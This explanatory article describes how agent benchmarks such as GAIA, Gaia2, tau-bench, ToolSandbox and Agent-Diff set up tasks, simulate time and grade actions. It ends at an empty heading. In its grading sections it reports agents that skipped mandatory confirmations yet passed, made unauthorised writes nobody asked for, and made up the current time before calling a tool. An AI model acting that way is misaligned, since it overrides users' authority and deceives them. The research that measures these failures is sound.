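# Testing AI agents under time pressure, noise and interruptions

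## What do these benchmarks test, and where did they come from?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a method for scoring them, that researchers use to measure how well AI systems do work on a person's behalf. An *agent* here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that works towards a goal by calling tools over many steps. In most agent benchmarks, the environment doesn't change on its own while the agent works. In a newer group, messages arrive, deadlines pass, tools fail and people change their minds, whether or not the agent is ready. The tasks in this newer group are mostly the kind of errands people do on their phones.

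*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta that runs on a simulated smartphone. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to write to each of the colleagues on today's calendar and find out who is ordering the cab. If three minutes pass without a reply, the agent should order one itself.

An agent can get this wrong in many ways. It has to find today's meetings, work out who will be there, and write to each person separately in the right app. Then it has to watch the inbox while it waits, because a colleague may reply in the second minute and make the cab order unnecessary. If the agent misses that reply, the user ends up with two cabs. It may also deliberate too long and order late. Gaia2's checking program counts a timed action as punctual only if it comes no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Meanwhile, the cab app may return an error,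 or an unrelated message may distract the agent.

A *tool* is a function that the agent can call, such as "search emails" or "order a ride". Gaia2's phone has twelve apps with 101 tools in total. Calls that only look something up are *read actions*, and calls that change the state of the world are *write actions*. Repeating a write action can do more harm, since ordering a cab twice means paying a second fare, while reading the calendar twice only takes a few extra seconds.

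A language model acts through the software around it, called the *scaffold*, which feeds it observations, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. The standard scaffold is ReAct (short for "reason and act"), a loop that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced. In each round, the model writes a thought ("I need today's meetings") and then an action (a call to the calendar tool), and the scaffold returns an observation (the list of meetings) for the model to use in the next round. A *scenario* is one complete test case, with its starting state, request, scheduled events and way of checking success.

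Scores are usually reported as *pass@1*, the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt, averaged over runs. Froger and colleagues run every scenario three times to compute this average. A stricter measure, *pass^k*, is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all k attempts. It is easy to confuse with Pass@N. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on one agent system, defines Pass@N as the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds.

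Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can be much higher than pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, but a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or 41%. An agent that always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two also has a pass@1 of 80%, but its pass^4 is 80% too. The drop from pass@1 to pass^k therefore measures how erratic an agent is, which pass@1 alone does not show. Pass^k is the measure that matters for cab orders, because a customer can't pick the best of four attempts.

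### GAIA: easy for people, hard for machines

Gaia2 takes its name and approach from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. *GAIA* departed from the usual way of making tests harder for language models, which was to make them harder for people, with questions from law or graduate science. Models kept catching up on those tests. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which non-specialists scored 34.5%.

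One of the easier questions asks for the actual enrolment count of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed by the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90, and an annotator needed eight minutes and eight steps to find it. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the astronaut who appears smaller, find the astronaut group he belonged to, name the member of that group who spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes. Answering requires no expertise, but the agent has to complete a series of small steps without a mistake.

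GAIA has 466 questions in three levels, based roughly on how many steps and tools a human annotator needed. Each has one correct answer: a number, a few words or a short list. A program tidies up the formatting of the agent's answer and compares it with the stored one, with no partial credit or human judge. Mialon and colleagues call this "quasi exact match". To check the questions, two further annotators answered each one independently, and the team repaired or dropped any on which people disagreed for a reason other than a plain mistake. Only 68% passed this check as first written, and the whole process took about two hours of annotator time per question.

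| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| People, correct | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| People, average minutes | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4 alone, correct | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, correct | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

Overall, people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter) 15%. Mialon and colleagues picked the plugins by hand for each question, so 15% overstates GPT-4's ability at the time. The human figure comes from the same annotators who checked the questions, and it covers only questions that passed the check, which required at least one right answer out of two. This raises the human figure somewhat, but the effect is small compared with the 77-point gap.

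### Where GAIA stands now

The gap closed in less than three years. McKinney's *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* (2024) put the top score at 65% in December 2024. Steel.dev's *GAIA*, an unofficial list from April 2026 that is now out of date, has two systems tied for first place at 92.36%. The official ranking, Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, includes a score of 93.36% from the company CustomGPT.ai, dated June 3, 2026. The company reports in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) that its system correctly answered 281 of 301 questions whose answers are secret.

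The best systems now score about as well as people on GAIA. It would be too strong to say they score better, since the difference from the human score of 92% comes to about four questions, and the ranking lists only each system's best run. GAIA now has little use left for telling good systems from better ones.

The 93% is hard to interpret because it is the score of a whole system rather than a single model. CustomGPT.ai trained no model of its own. It combined models from several companies, using Claude for reasoning and Gemini for vision, and added layers of checking and fallback tools. Most of the other top entries are also combinations. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran individual models in two shared scaffolds on GAIA's public questions, and the best got 64.8%. Those were 2025 models, so part of the gap to 93% comes from progress since then, but the scaffold also accounts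 for a good deal of it. In the leaderboard's full table, *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its high reasoning setting gets 64% in one scaffold and 36% in the other.

In a more careful comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) also found that scores depend on the scaffold. The study tested five newer models with three scaffolds on Levels 1 and 2, with three attempts per question. For Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. For GPT-5.5 it was only 6 points. Opus did worst with the simple ReAct loop, but that scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. A GAIA score therefore describes a model and its scaffold together, and the same is true of every benchmark in this field.

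Another problem with scores on the public questions is that the answers to all 165 are on the web. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) points out that an agent that searches the web could look them up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) traced part of the strong performance of web-research agents on public benchmarks to leaked answers of this sort. Hugging Face, which hosts the GAIA ranking, has closed the half of it that covers the public questions as "no longer informative". Researchers still use these questions to try out new designs. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026), for example, tests its agents on all 165 and on a sample of 128 Gaia2 scenarios.

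Accuracy also doesn't measure consistency. Another Princeton page, *Benchmark: GAIA*, scores consistency across repeated runs separately. The most accurate agent there, at 79.2%, scores 0.84 out of 1 for reaching the same outcome each time. The least accurate, at 12.9%, also scores 0.84 because it fails consistently.

### From questions to a world that moves

Even a perfect GAIA score would be weak evidence that an agent could handle the cab errand, because GAIA grades only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade the steps leading to it, since many routes can be right. This is harmless for a question, where visiting the wrong web page along the way hurts nobody, but an agent running an errand can do harm by emailing the wrong person, even if it goes on to finish the task.

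Agents in GAIA may click through websites, but they also perform no write actions, such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left such tasks for later because testing them without spamming real websites would take careful thought. They treated changes in the world as a source of error and tried to remove it through question design. Their instructions told annotators to choose questions whose answers would never change, and the questions named the version of any web page that might change.

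Other research teams supplied the missing actions by building closed worlds in which an agent could do no damage. WebArena has working websites, AppWorld has simulated everyday apps, and tau-bench has customer-service conversations in which the agent can change the customer's records. Froger and colleagues class all three as *synchronous*, meaning that the world changes only when the agent acts. They class GAIA, where the agent has nothing to change and only the final answer counts, as *static*. In a synchronous test, an agent that thinks for ten minutes before ordering the cab does as well as one that orders at once, and no reply can arrive while it thinks.

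An *asynchronous environment* has its own clock and events, which advance whether or not the agent acts. Gaia2 adopted this kind of environment. Hugging Face's announcement, *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), gives the reasons: GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy, its hardest were nearly solved, and it was "read-only", whereas Gaia2 lets agents read and write. Gaia2 keeps GAIA's principle that the tasks should be simple for people. The difficulty comes from what happens around the task and takes three main forms.

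The first is *time*. An agent fails if it takes the right action at the wrong moment. One Gaia2 request is to buy a pair of red running shoes as soon as size 6 becomes available for less than $100. Finding the shoes and placing the order are easy, but the agent has to be watching when the listing changes and then order quickly.

*Noise* is disturbance that is irrelevant to the task and not malicious. For example, a cab app might return an error even though the agent filled in everything correctly, a tool's inputs might have changed since the agent last read its description, or spam might arrive. The agent should work around these problems and continue toward the same goal.

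An *interruption* is new information that arrives midway through a task and may change what the agent should do. In another Gaia2 scenario, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with a friend, Kaida. Kaida may reply by suggesting a different property or time. If she does, an agent that completes the original plan fails.

An agent should persist through noise but change its plan when interrupted, yet both can arrive as a notification of a new message. Gaia2's annotators deliberately add decoy events, such as a message that looks like the awaited reply but isn't, so an agent cannot pass by reacting to everything or ignoring everything. It has to read the message and work out whether it matters to the task. GAIA never tested that skill, and strength in the skills it did test was a poor guide to performance on Gaia2's harder scenarios. When Gaia2 appeared, Hugging Face noted that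 the best models were already close to solving its search and simple multi-step tasks, but still failed most of the time in scenarios with changing circumstances, faulty tools or deadlines.

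## How does the simulated world keep moving while the agent works?

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform for building simulated worlds that change on their own. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the platform and gave a first account of Gaia2. The platform treats everything that happens as an *event*, whether the agent sends an email, a friend replies or a driver cancels a ride. A queue holds future events, and a log records past ones.

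An *app* in ARE is a small program with its own data and tools. The email app has an inbox and tools for searching it, sending messages and deleting them. Labels on each tool show whether it reads or writes data and who may use it. The agent and the user can both send messages, for example, but only the simulation can use the tool that delivers a friend's message to the user. Every ARE world also has two standard apps, one that carries messages between the user and the agent and one that lets the agent check the time or wait.

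The events in a scenario form a dependency graph, and an event can happen only after every event it depends on has happened. The scenario's writer can also add delays, such as a reply that comes 30 seconds after the agent sends a message. If the agent never sends the message, the reply never comes. Some events are conditional, such as a cancellation that happens only if the agent has booked a ride. Others stop the run if the agent misses a milestone.

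With the same starting state and random seed, the simulation always unfolds the same way. Runs differ because the agent may choose different actions or take longer over them.

### What the clock does while the model thinks

A loop drives the simulation. At each tick, it checks whether any conditions have come true, carries out the events that are due and moves the clock forward. The default tick in Meta's *Environment API* is one second. As Meta's *Foundations* explains, the loop runs in parallel with the agent, so the simulation continues while the agent works.

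Most of the models Gaia2 tests run on other companies' servers, which can fail or refuse requests when they're busy. When Andrews and colleagues ran experiments in real time, these models scored lower, largely because the companies limited how often the agent could query them. The team left those results out because nobody could have reproduced them.

By default, ARE therefore stops the clock whenever the scaffold queries the model, measures how long the model takes to generate its answer, and then moves the clock forward by that amount. If the server fails twice and the model then takes 40 seconds to generate an answer, the simulated clock advances by 40 seconds, and any message due in that time arrives. The time lost to the two failures isn't counted. This rule for converting generation time into simulated time is a *clock protocol*. ARE has another, which advances the clock by one second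 per action.

Strictly speaking, the Gaia2 world pauses while the model thinks and catches up afterwards. This makes no difference to an agent in a ReAct loop, which can't look at anything until it has finished its thought. But it means nothing can interrupt a thought. If a colleague replies one second into a 40-second thought about ordering the cab, the agent sees the reply only after it has placed the order.

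Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, is synchronous instead, and it delivers all the new purchases together each simulated morning.

Waiting in ARE takes much less real time than thinking. The agent can call one tool to wait for a set period or another to wait for the next notification. Either call makes ARE jump from one scheduled event to the next instead of counting each second, so a scenario that spans hours can run in minutes. In the cab errand, the three-minute wait for replies passes almost at once in real time, but the simulated clock still advances by three minutes.

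The clock also stops between *turns*. A turn begins when the agent receives a request or news of an event, and ends when it reports back to the user. A slow user therefore can't make the agent late. The run ends when the agent completes the last turn, fails the check at the end of any turn, or exceeds a limit, such as 200 steps.

### How news reaches the agent

The agent learns about events through *notifications*, much as people do on their phones. A notification policy lists the kinds of event that trigger one, and researchers can choose between three levels:

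| Level | What triggers a notification |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user only |
| Medium (used in Gaia2) | Also emails and chat messages, changes that other people make to calendar events, updates to orders, and cancelled or completed rides |
| High | Also new products, discount codes, new apartment listings and changes in a cab's status |

Notifications wait in a queue ordered by time. According to Meta's *Notifications*, the scaffold collects them at the start of each step and adds them to the text the model reads.

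The agent can also check for updates itself, and sometimes it has to. At the medium level, a new product in the shop triggers no notification, so in the running-shoes task the agent has to keep checking the shop.

Froger and colleagues show how the parts work together in a two-turn scenario. The user first asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother. The agent looks through the messages, writes to the mother in the Chats app and tells the user it has done so, which ends the first turn. The simulation pauses, and the verifier (the program that decides whether a run succeeded) checks the agent's work.

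In the second turn, the user asks the agent to pass the password on to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for a reply in Chats, where it had sent the request, but the mother replies by email. Her email was in the event graph from the start, and it triggers a notification because Gaia2 uses the medium level. The agent stops searching Chats, opens the email, sends the password to the father and reports to the user.

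An agent that checked only Chats would never find the password. This scenario would be harder at the low level, because the agent would have to think to check the inbox on its own.

### The phone and its owners

Gaia2's simulated phone has the two apps that come with every ARE world and ten ordinary ones, which cover email, two kinds of messaging, contacts, a calendar, shopping, cabs, files, apartment listings and city crime rates. The phone comes in ten versions, which Meta calls *universes*. They share the same apps and rules, but each belongs to a different fictional person, such as a retired French physics professor or a professional athlete from China.

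A universe holds about 400,000 tokens of text on average (a token is a piece of text, typically a little shorter than a word), or about 800,000 including the structure in which the apps store it. Neither figure counts the contents of the files. The original tests required models that could take in at least 128,000 tokens at once, which is far less than a whole universe, and a run fails if the text given to the model exceeds its limit. Agents therefore have to search for what they need.

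The benchmark has 800 different scenarios, with 160 in each of five splits. Two more splits reuse some of them under harder conditions.

| Split | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes, sometimes in a particular order | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps to answer a question | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
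| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is impossible, contradictory or unclear, and tell the user | Book yoga at 6 pm on six days, and ask about any conflicts |
| Adaptability | Revise a plan when its own actions lead to something new | Arrange a property viewing with Kaida, who may suggest another one |
| Time | Act at the right moment | Order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes |
| Noise | Do a reused task despite faulty tools and irrelevant events | The Kaida task with random tool errors |
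| Agent2Agent | Do a reused task by working through other agents | The question about friends, with an agent in charge of each app |

The reused scenarios come from Gaia2-mini, a subset of 160 spread evenly over the first five splits. Running them once with noise and once with other agents adds 320 scenarios, bringing the total to 1,120. Meta's *Gaia2 and Leaderboard Submission* weights all seven splits equally in the overall score, so each task in Gaia2-mini counts much more than each of the other 640.

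In Agent2Agent, the main agent can't use an app's tools or see what they return. It has to explain what it needs to a second agent, which controls the app, does the work and sends back a report. By default, both agents use the same model. The reused scenarios needed no new annotation, because the correct changes to the phone are the same even if a tool fails once or another agent makes the changes.

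The splits overlap somewhat. A Time task usually needs some searching too, and Froger and colleagues describe the splits as dominant "flavors" instead of separate skills. They tried creating tasks that deliberately combined three or more skills, but these felt unnatural and it was hard to tell why agents failed them.

Time scenarios differ in what triggers the action and how often the agent must act. In some, the agent acts after a set time, for example by sending Jo a follow-up message in two minutes if she hasn't replied. In others, it acts when something happens, such as a pair of shoes coming into stock. The agent may have to act once or repeatedly, for instance by spending the next two minutes deleting every email that mentions "Black Friday".

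### How annotators write a scenario

An annotator explores one of the universes and thinks of a task. They write the user's request, then draw the event graph in a visual editor. The graph contains the outside events, such as replies and cancellations, and the *oracle actions*, the minimal set of write actions that solve the task. The verifier later compares the agent's actions with the oracle actions.

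Annotators can easily make mistakes. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a request to delete every contact who hasn't written to the user in the past month. If there are ten or more such contacts, an annotator can miss one, and an agent that does the task correctly would then be marked as failing.

The editor catches structural errors as the annotator works, such as an event that doesn't connect back to the user's first request or a turn that doesn't end with a message to the user. A second and a third annotator then solve the task without seeing earlier solutions, and can reword an unclear request. A fourth compares the three solutions and can reject the scenario if they are inconsistent.

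Finally, the team checks how often models succeed at each scenario. One that they always pass is probably too easy, while one that they never pass may be broken or just hard. This check found several broken scenarios that the human reviewers had missed.

The decoy events go into Adaptability and Time scenarios. Annotators design each one for its scenario, whereas the irrelevant events in the Noise split arrive at random.

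In scenarios with several turns, the annotator has to plan later events assuming the agent has done the right thing so far, but a real agent may not have. For example, a friend can't reply to an email that the agent never sent. ARE handles this by checking each turn and starting the next one only if the agent passed. In the password scenario, an agent that fails to write to the mother never gets the second request. Gaia2's private test set uses a simpler rule and starts the next turn whenever the agent reports to the user, whether or not its work was correct.

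### Where the simulation falls short of real life

Nearly everything on the phone is synthetic. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta, generated the messages, emails and calendars from short descriptions of fictional people. It generated the contacts first, so that the people in the other apps would match them, and the calendar one week at a time, using a summary of the week before. The exceptions include the shops, which each stock 500 products from a public Amazon dataset, and the files, which are the same on all ten phones and come largely from Wikipedia and other public sources.

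This keeps names and addresses consistent, but other details can still conflict. Someone might send chat messages during a meeting on their calendar. Two people may seem close in their emails but distant in their chats. A message may mention a photo that isn't on the phone. The checks by several annotators should stop most of these conflicts from affecting the correct answer, but the conflicts could still confuse an agent that reads more widely than the annotators did.

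The scenarios in Gaia2's Time split last at most five minutes, which made them easier to write and run, though ARE can simulate weeks. Gaia2 therefore doesn't test whether an agent remembers to do something the next day. The short limit also makes a model's speed matter more than it would in many real errands. A minute of thought uses a fifth of a five-minute scenario, but hardly matters when the deadline is hours away.

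Events also happen in a tidier order than in real life. In Adaptability scenarios, nothing changes until the agent has finished the first part of the task and reported to the user. Kaida can't suggest a different property while the agent is still arranging the first viewing.

Perhaps the largest concession is that the requests spell out what the agent should do. A program can grade a scenario only if there is one right set of actions, so annotators have to remove most of the room for judgment. In a scenario Froger and colleagues presented in April 2026, the user asks the agent to schedule calls with Kaitlyn and Adelaide, update the calendar if either reschedules, cancel and notify people if the calls conflict, and email anyone who cancels to ask for a new time. Adelaide then cancels and Kaitlyn reschedules. The agent has to notice both changes and apply the right instruction to each, but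 it doesn't have to work out what the user would want.

Ambiguity scenarios have the same limitation. The annotators' guidelines require the user to ask the agent to report problems, because people differ in how often they want questions. The scenario also ends once the agent has reported the problem, so the user never answers. A good score on this split is evidence that an agent can spot a conflict when told to look for one, but much weaker evidence that it would stop and ask without that instruction, or make good use of the answer.

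## How is an agent graded when its actions change things?

GAIA's grading program only had to compare a short answer with a stored one. When an agent can send messages, order cabs and edit calendars, a grading program has to check what the agent changed, and researchers disagree about how. Some check only the *end state*, which is the contents of all apps, files or databases when the run is over. Others also check the actions that led there. If an agent invites the wrong person to a meeting, cancels the invitation and invites the right one, the calendar may end up the same as if it had made no mistake, and then only the second method can detect the error.

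### Comparing the end state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses end states to grade customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while looking up and changing records.

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The right outcome is to return the bottle, which saves her $54.04, compared with $41.64 for the exchange.

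The annotators recorded the single write action that produces this outcome: a return request with her order number, the bottle and her credit card. After the conversation, the grading program makes two checks:

- The final database must be identical to the one that the recorded action produces.
- The agent's messages to the customer must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

Each of the two checks gives a 1 or a 0, and the program multiplies the results, so a run passes only if both checks succeed. The agent can look up anything and take the conversation in any direction.

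*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes how one benchmark makes such a comparison. The program reduces the agent's final database to a *hash*, a short code that identifies its contents. It then resets the database, replays the reference solution and computes a second hash to compare with the first.

This grading method only works if each task has exactly one right outcome. If Mei's instructions didn't say how she wanted her refund, the simulated customer might name a different card on each run, and the database would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the wording until they found no ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those on which the agent rarely or never succeeded.

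Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing run may not be a good one. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return. An agent that skips this step passes because it leaves the database in the same state as one that asks.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for such lapses in 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned full marks on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule, for example by skipping a confirmation or a required tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state while breaking a mandatory rule. The 83% figure is for one older model and includes any breach, however minor. It is therefore weaker evidence that agents often harm customers than that procedural breaches go undetected when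 only the end state is graded.

End-state comparison can also fail a good run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a tau2-bench task about booking a flight. Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the planned one, but the run counted as a failure.

### Testing for unwanted changes

Researchers can write tests for what should and should not have changed, instead of storing one exact database. Harsh Trivedi and colleagues took this approach in AppWorld, which they introduced in 2024. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld has 750 tasks across nine apps, and its tests check both whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unintended changes.

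*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind. Its 224 tasks run on copies of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The grading program saves the database before and after each run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. It then compares this list with the task's assertions, which specify each expected change's type, table and values, and how many such changes there should be. A run fails if the agent makes any change that no assertion explains, except in fields the task marks as ignored, such as the time of the last update.

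In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. It should delete the misfiled copy, read the other and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. An agent that did all this but also renamed a folder would fail.

Assertions are more flexible than tau-bench's grading. For example, an assertion can require a message to contain a certain word and leave the rest of the wording open. Pysklo and colleagues present their check for unrelated changes as another advance, because they say tau-bench checks only the target state. But Yao and colleagues, who built tau-bench, say the whole database has to match, so a stray change would fail a run there too.

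*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether agents make changes that nobody asked for. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the write actions that the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software fault that also has an open ticket in the ticket system. Four of the 11 models sent the reply but also added a comment to the ticket, and a check that looked only for the reply would pass them.

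Of the runs that met the goal, 252 (12.8%) included an unauthorised write. This overstates how often agents make unwanted changes when they really succeed, because 192 of the 252 came from deliberately ambiguous tasks. In these tasks, the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, but the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the other tasks, 60 of the 1,477 runs that met the goal (4.1%) included an unauthorised write.

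A strict list of permitted changes can also penalise reasonable initiative. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged a sample of 106 write actions without seeing the program's verdicts. A majority thought the user had authorised six of the 58 writes that the program had flagged. There was no majority for calling any of the 48 writes it had allowed unauthorised, but 28 of the 106 writes produced no clear majority.

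Before-and-after comparison also can't detect temporary changes. Suppose an agent posts a confidential message in the wrong Slack channel and deletes it a minute later. Colleagues may have read it, but if deletion removes the record, the two copies of the database show no difference and the run passes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this by checking every successful write in the run's log.

### Milestones and minefields

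*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple with 1,032 scenarios, grades agents on events during the run as well as on the result. A *milestone* is an event that must happen, and a *minefield* is one that must not.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The agent turns on cellular service.
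2. It searches the contacts for the recipient, either before or after turning on the service.
3. It calls the tool that sends the message, after completing both of the earlier steps.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text.

The grading program has a snapshot of the databases for every turn of the conversation. It gives each pairing of a milestone and a snapshot a similarity between 0 and 1, then picks the set of pairings with the highest average similarity that keeps to the required order. If the first three milestones match fully and the fourth scores 0.8 because the wording is a little off, the run scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.95. The program multiplies the similarities within a milestone, so a wrong phone number would bring the fourth milestone down to zero however good the text was.

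If the agent hits a minefield, the score for the whole run drops to zero. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in scenarios that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent has no way to get the current time, so it shouldn't call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool anyway, so it scored zero.

These impossible scenarios reward agents that do very little. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 76.8 out of 100 on them, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Across all scenarios, Mistral scored 29.8 and GPT-4o scored 73.0. Lu and colleagues attribute the weak models' high scores to poor tool use rather than good judgment.

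Milestones can show more about a failed run than a single verdict does, such as that an agent solved the connection problem but ran out of turns. But they also tie the score to the route the author expected. An agent that took the recipient's number from an old message instead of the contacts would miss the second milestone and lose a quarter of its marks, even though it sent the right message to the right person.

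Converting the score to a pass or fail can cause the opposite error. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts any score above 0.55 as a success. Under that rule, an agent that reaches three of four milestones passes with 0.75, even if the one it missed was the user's goal.

ToolSandbox penalizes an unwanted change only if the scenario's author anticipated it. Besides minefields, the author can add a guardrail, which checks whether a particular database changed between two milestones. Writing these checks takes many rounds of revision and a close knowledge of the tools, which Lu and colleagues see as an obstacle to expanding the benchmark.

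### How Gaia2 matches actions

Gaia2's verifier doesn't compare databases. It checks the agent's write actions against the annotators' oracle actions and ignores read actions, so an agent can search as much as it likes. As Froger and colleagues describe it, the verifier takes these steps for each turn:

1. **Count the calls.** For every write tool, the agent must have made exactly as many calls as the oracle actions contain. One message too many fails the run at this point.
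2. **Sort the oracle actions** so that each comes after the actions it depends on.
3. **Look for a match for each oracle action** among the agent's calls to the same tool, leaving out calls that already have a match. Some inputs have to be identical, such as the identifier of the email that the agent is answering. For free text, a language model reads the user's request and both versions, and judges whether they are equivalent. It has guidelines for each tool, which for emails include checking the signature.
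4. **Check the order.** Everything that the oracle action depends on must already have a match earlier in the agent's run. If actions A and B both depend on C, the agent may do C, A, B or C, B, A, but C has to come first.
5. **Check the timing**, if the oracle action is due more than one second after the action or event it depends on. The agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.
6. **Pass the run** only if every oracle action has a match.

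Some actions are due immediately, such as buying shoes as soon as they come into stock. Annotators give these a two-second delay so that the timing check applies. In practice, the agent has 27 seconds from the moment the shoes appear.

A shortened version of the cab errand shows how the timing works. The agent has only one colleague to ask, Jo, who never replies. There are three oracle actions. The cab order is due 180 seconds after the message, so the verifier accepts it between 175 and 205 seconds after the message.

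| Oracle action | Run that passes | Run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Jo who is ordering the cab | 0:40 | 0:40 |
| Order the cab 180 seconds later | 3:48 (188 seconds later) | 4:10 (210 seconds later) |
| Tell the user | 3:55 | 4:17 |

Both agents make the right calls in the right order, with suitable wording, but the second orders the cab five seconds too late and fails the whole scenario, with no partial credit. The 30-second window starts when the agent sends its message, so an agent that had spent another minute finding Jo's details would still have 30 seconds to order the cab.

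Now suppose an agent orders the cab on time and then sends Jo a second message to say it's coming. Many users would appreciate this, but the run fails at the verifier's first step because it contains two chat messages and the oracle actions contain only one.

### Should the route count?

Froger and colleagues chose to match actions partly for safety. They compare an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it with one that gets it right the first time. Both can reach the same end state, but the agent that corrected itself fails under the counting rule because it made more calls than the oracle actions contain. Froger and colleagues add that annotators find a sequence of actions easier to write and understand than a list of differences between databases. Checking individual actions also makes it easier to tell which ones deserve credit when developers use the scores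 to train a model.

Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. In its engineers' experience, tests that require specific steps in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers didn't foresee. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated workplace services, adds that comparing databases gives the same result every time, which a language-model judge may not.

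Anthropic's objection applies only partly to Gaia2, whose verifier ignores read actions and lets the agent do independent tasks in any order. But the verifier is rigid about which write actions it accepts. If the oracle action uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text to the same person through Messages, the phone's other messaging app, the run fails. The verifier is designed for requests that leave no such choice open.

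An exact comparison of end states would fail that run too, since the message would be in the wrong app's database. End-state grading allows any sequence of actions, but its strict form requires one specific end state. The following table applies the rules of each method to four runs.

| What the agent does | Exact end state (tau-bench) | Tests on changes (Agent-Diff) | Milestones (ToolSandbox) | Action matching (Gaia2) |
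|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an event in the wrong place, deletes it and adds it correctly | Pass, if the deleted event leaves no trace | Pass, if the deleted event leaves no trace | Full marks, unless a guardrail covers the calendar | Fail |
| Uses Messages where the annotator used Chats | Fail | Pass, if the test accepts either app | Loses marks, unless the milestone accepts either app | Fail |
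| Orders the cab five minutes late | Pass, if the database doesn't store the time | Pass, unless a test covers the time | Full marks | Fail |
| Does the task, then comments on a related ticket | Fail | Fail | Full marks, unless a guardrail covers tickets | Fail |

Grading by end state also doesn't always remove the need for a language model, because any method has trouble with free text. Two good emails rarely have the same wording. Tau-bench gets around this by searching the agent's messages for fixed strings such as "54.04". *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that grades mainly by end state, adds a yes-or-no criterion in plain language to 30 of its cases, for requirements that can't be checked in the database. Gaia2 needs a language model as a judge because its agents write so many messages, and it would still need one if it compared end states. Its verifier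 agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs.

Whether a corrected mistake should count depends on who else it affected, but Gaia2's counting rule doesn't make this distinction. If an agent puts a private reminder on the wrong day and fixes it a second later, the user has lost nothing, and failing the run seems harsh. If it emails a salary figure to the wrong person before sending it to the right one, it can't undo the damage.

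In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorised write under the default rules. Counting only writes that people outside the workspace could see cut the figure to 7.6%, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The benchmark reports separately whether an agent reached the goal and whether it made unauthorised writes, so readers can see when it did both, which a single pass or fail would hide.

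The case for grading actions rather than the end state is stronger when a test has a running clock. A cab ordered after eight minutes may leave the same booking in the database as one ordered after three. If the database stores the time, an exact comparison would fail almost every agent, since hardly any would order at the recorded second. The final contents of the phone also depend on which replies and spam messages arrived before the run ended. Researchers could write end-state tests that tolerate differences in timing and ignore changes the agent didn't cause, but they would then be reconstructing from the database much of what the action log already records.

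## Can the grading be trusted?

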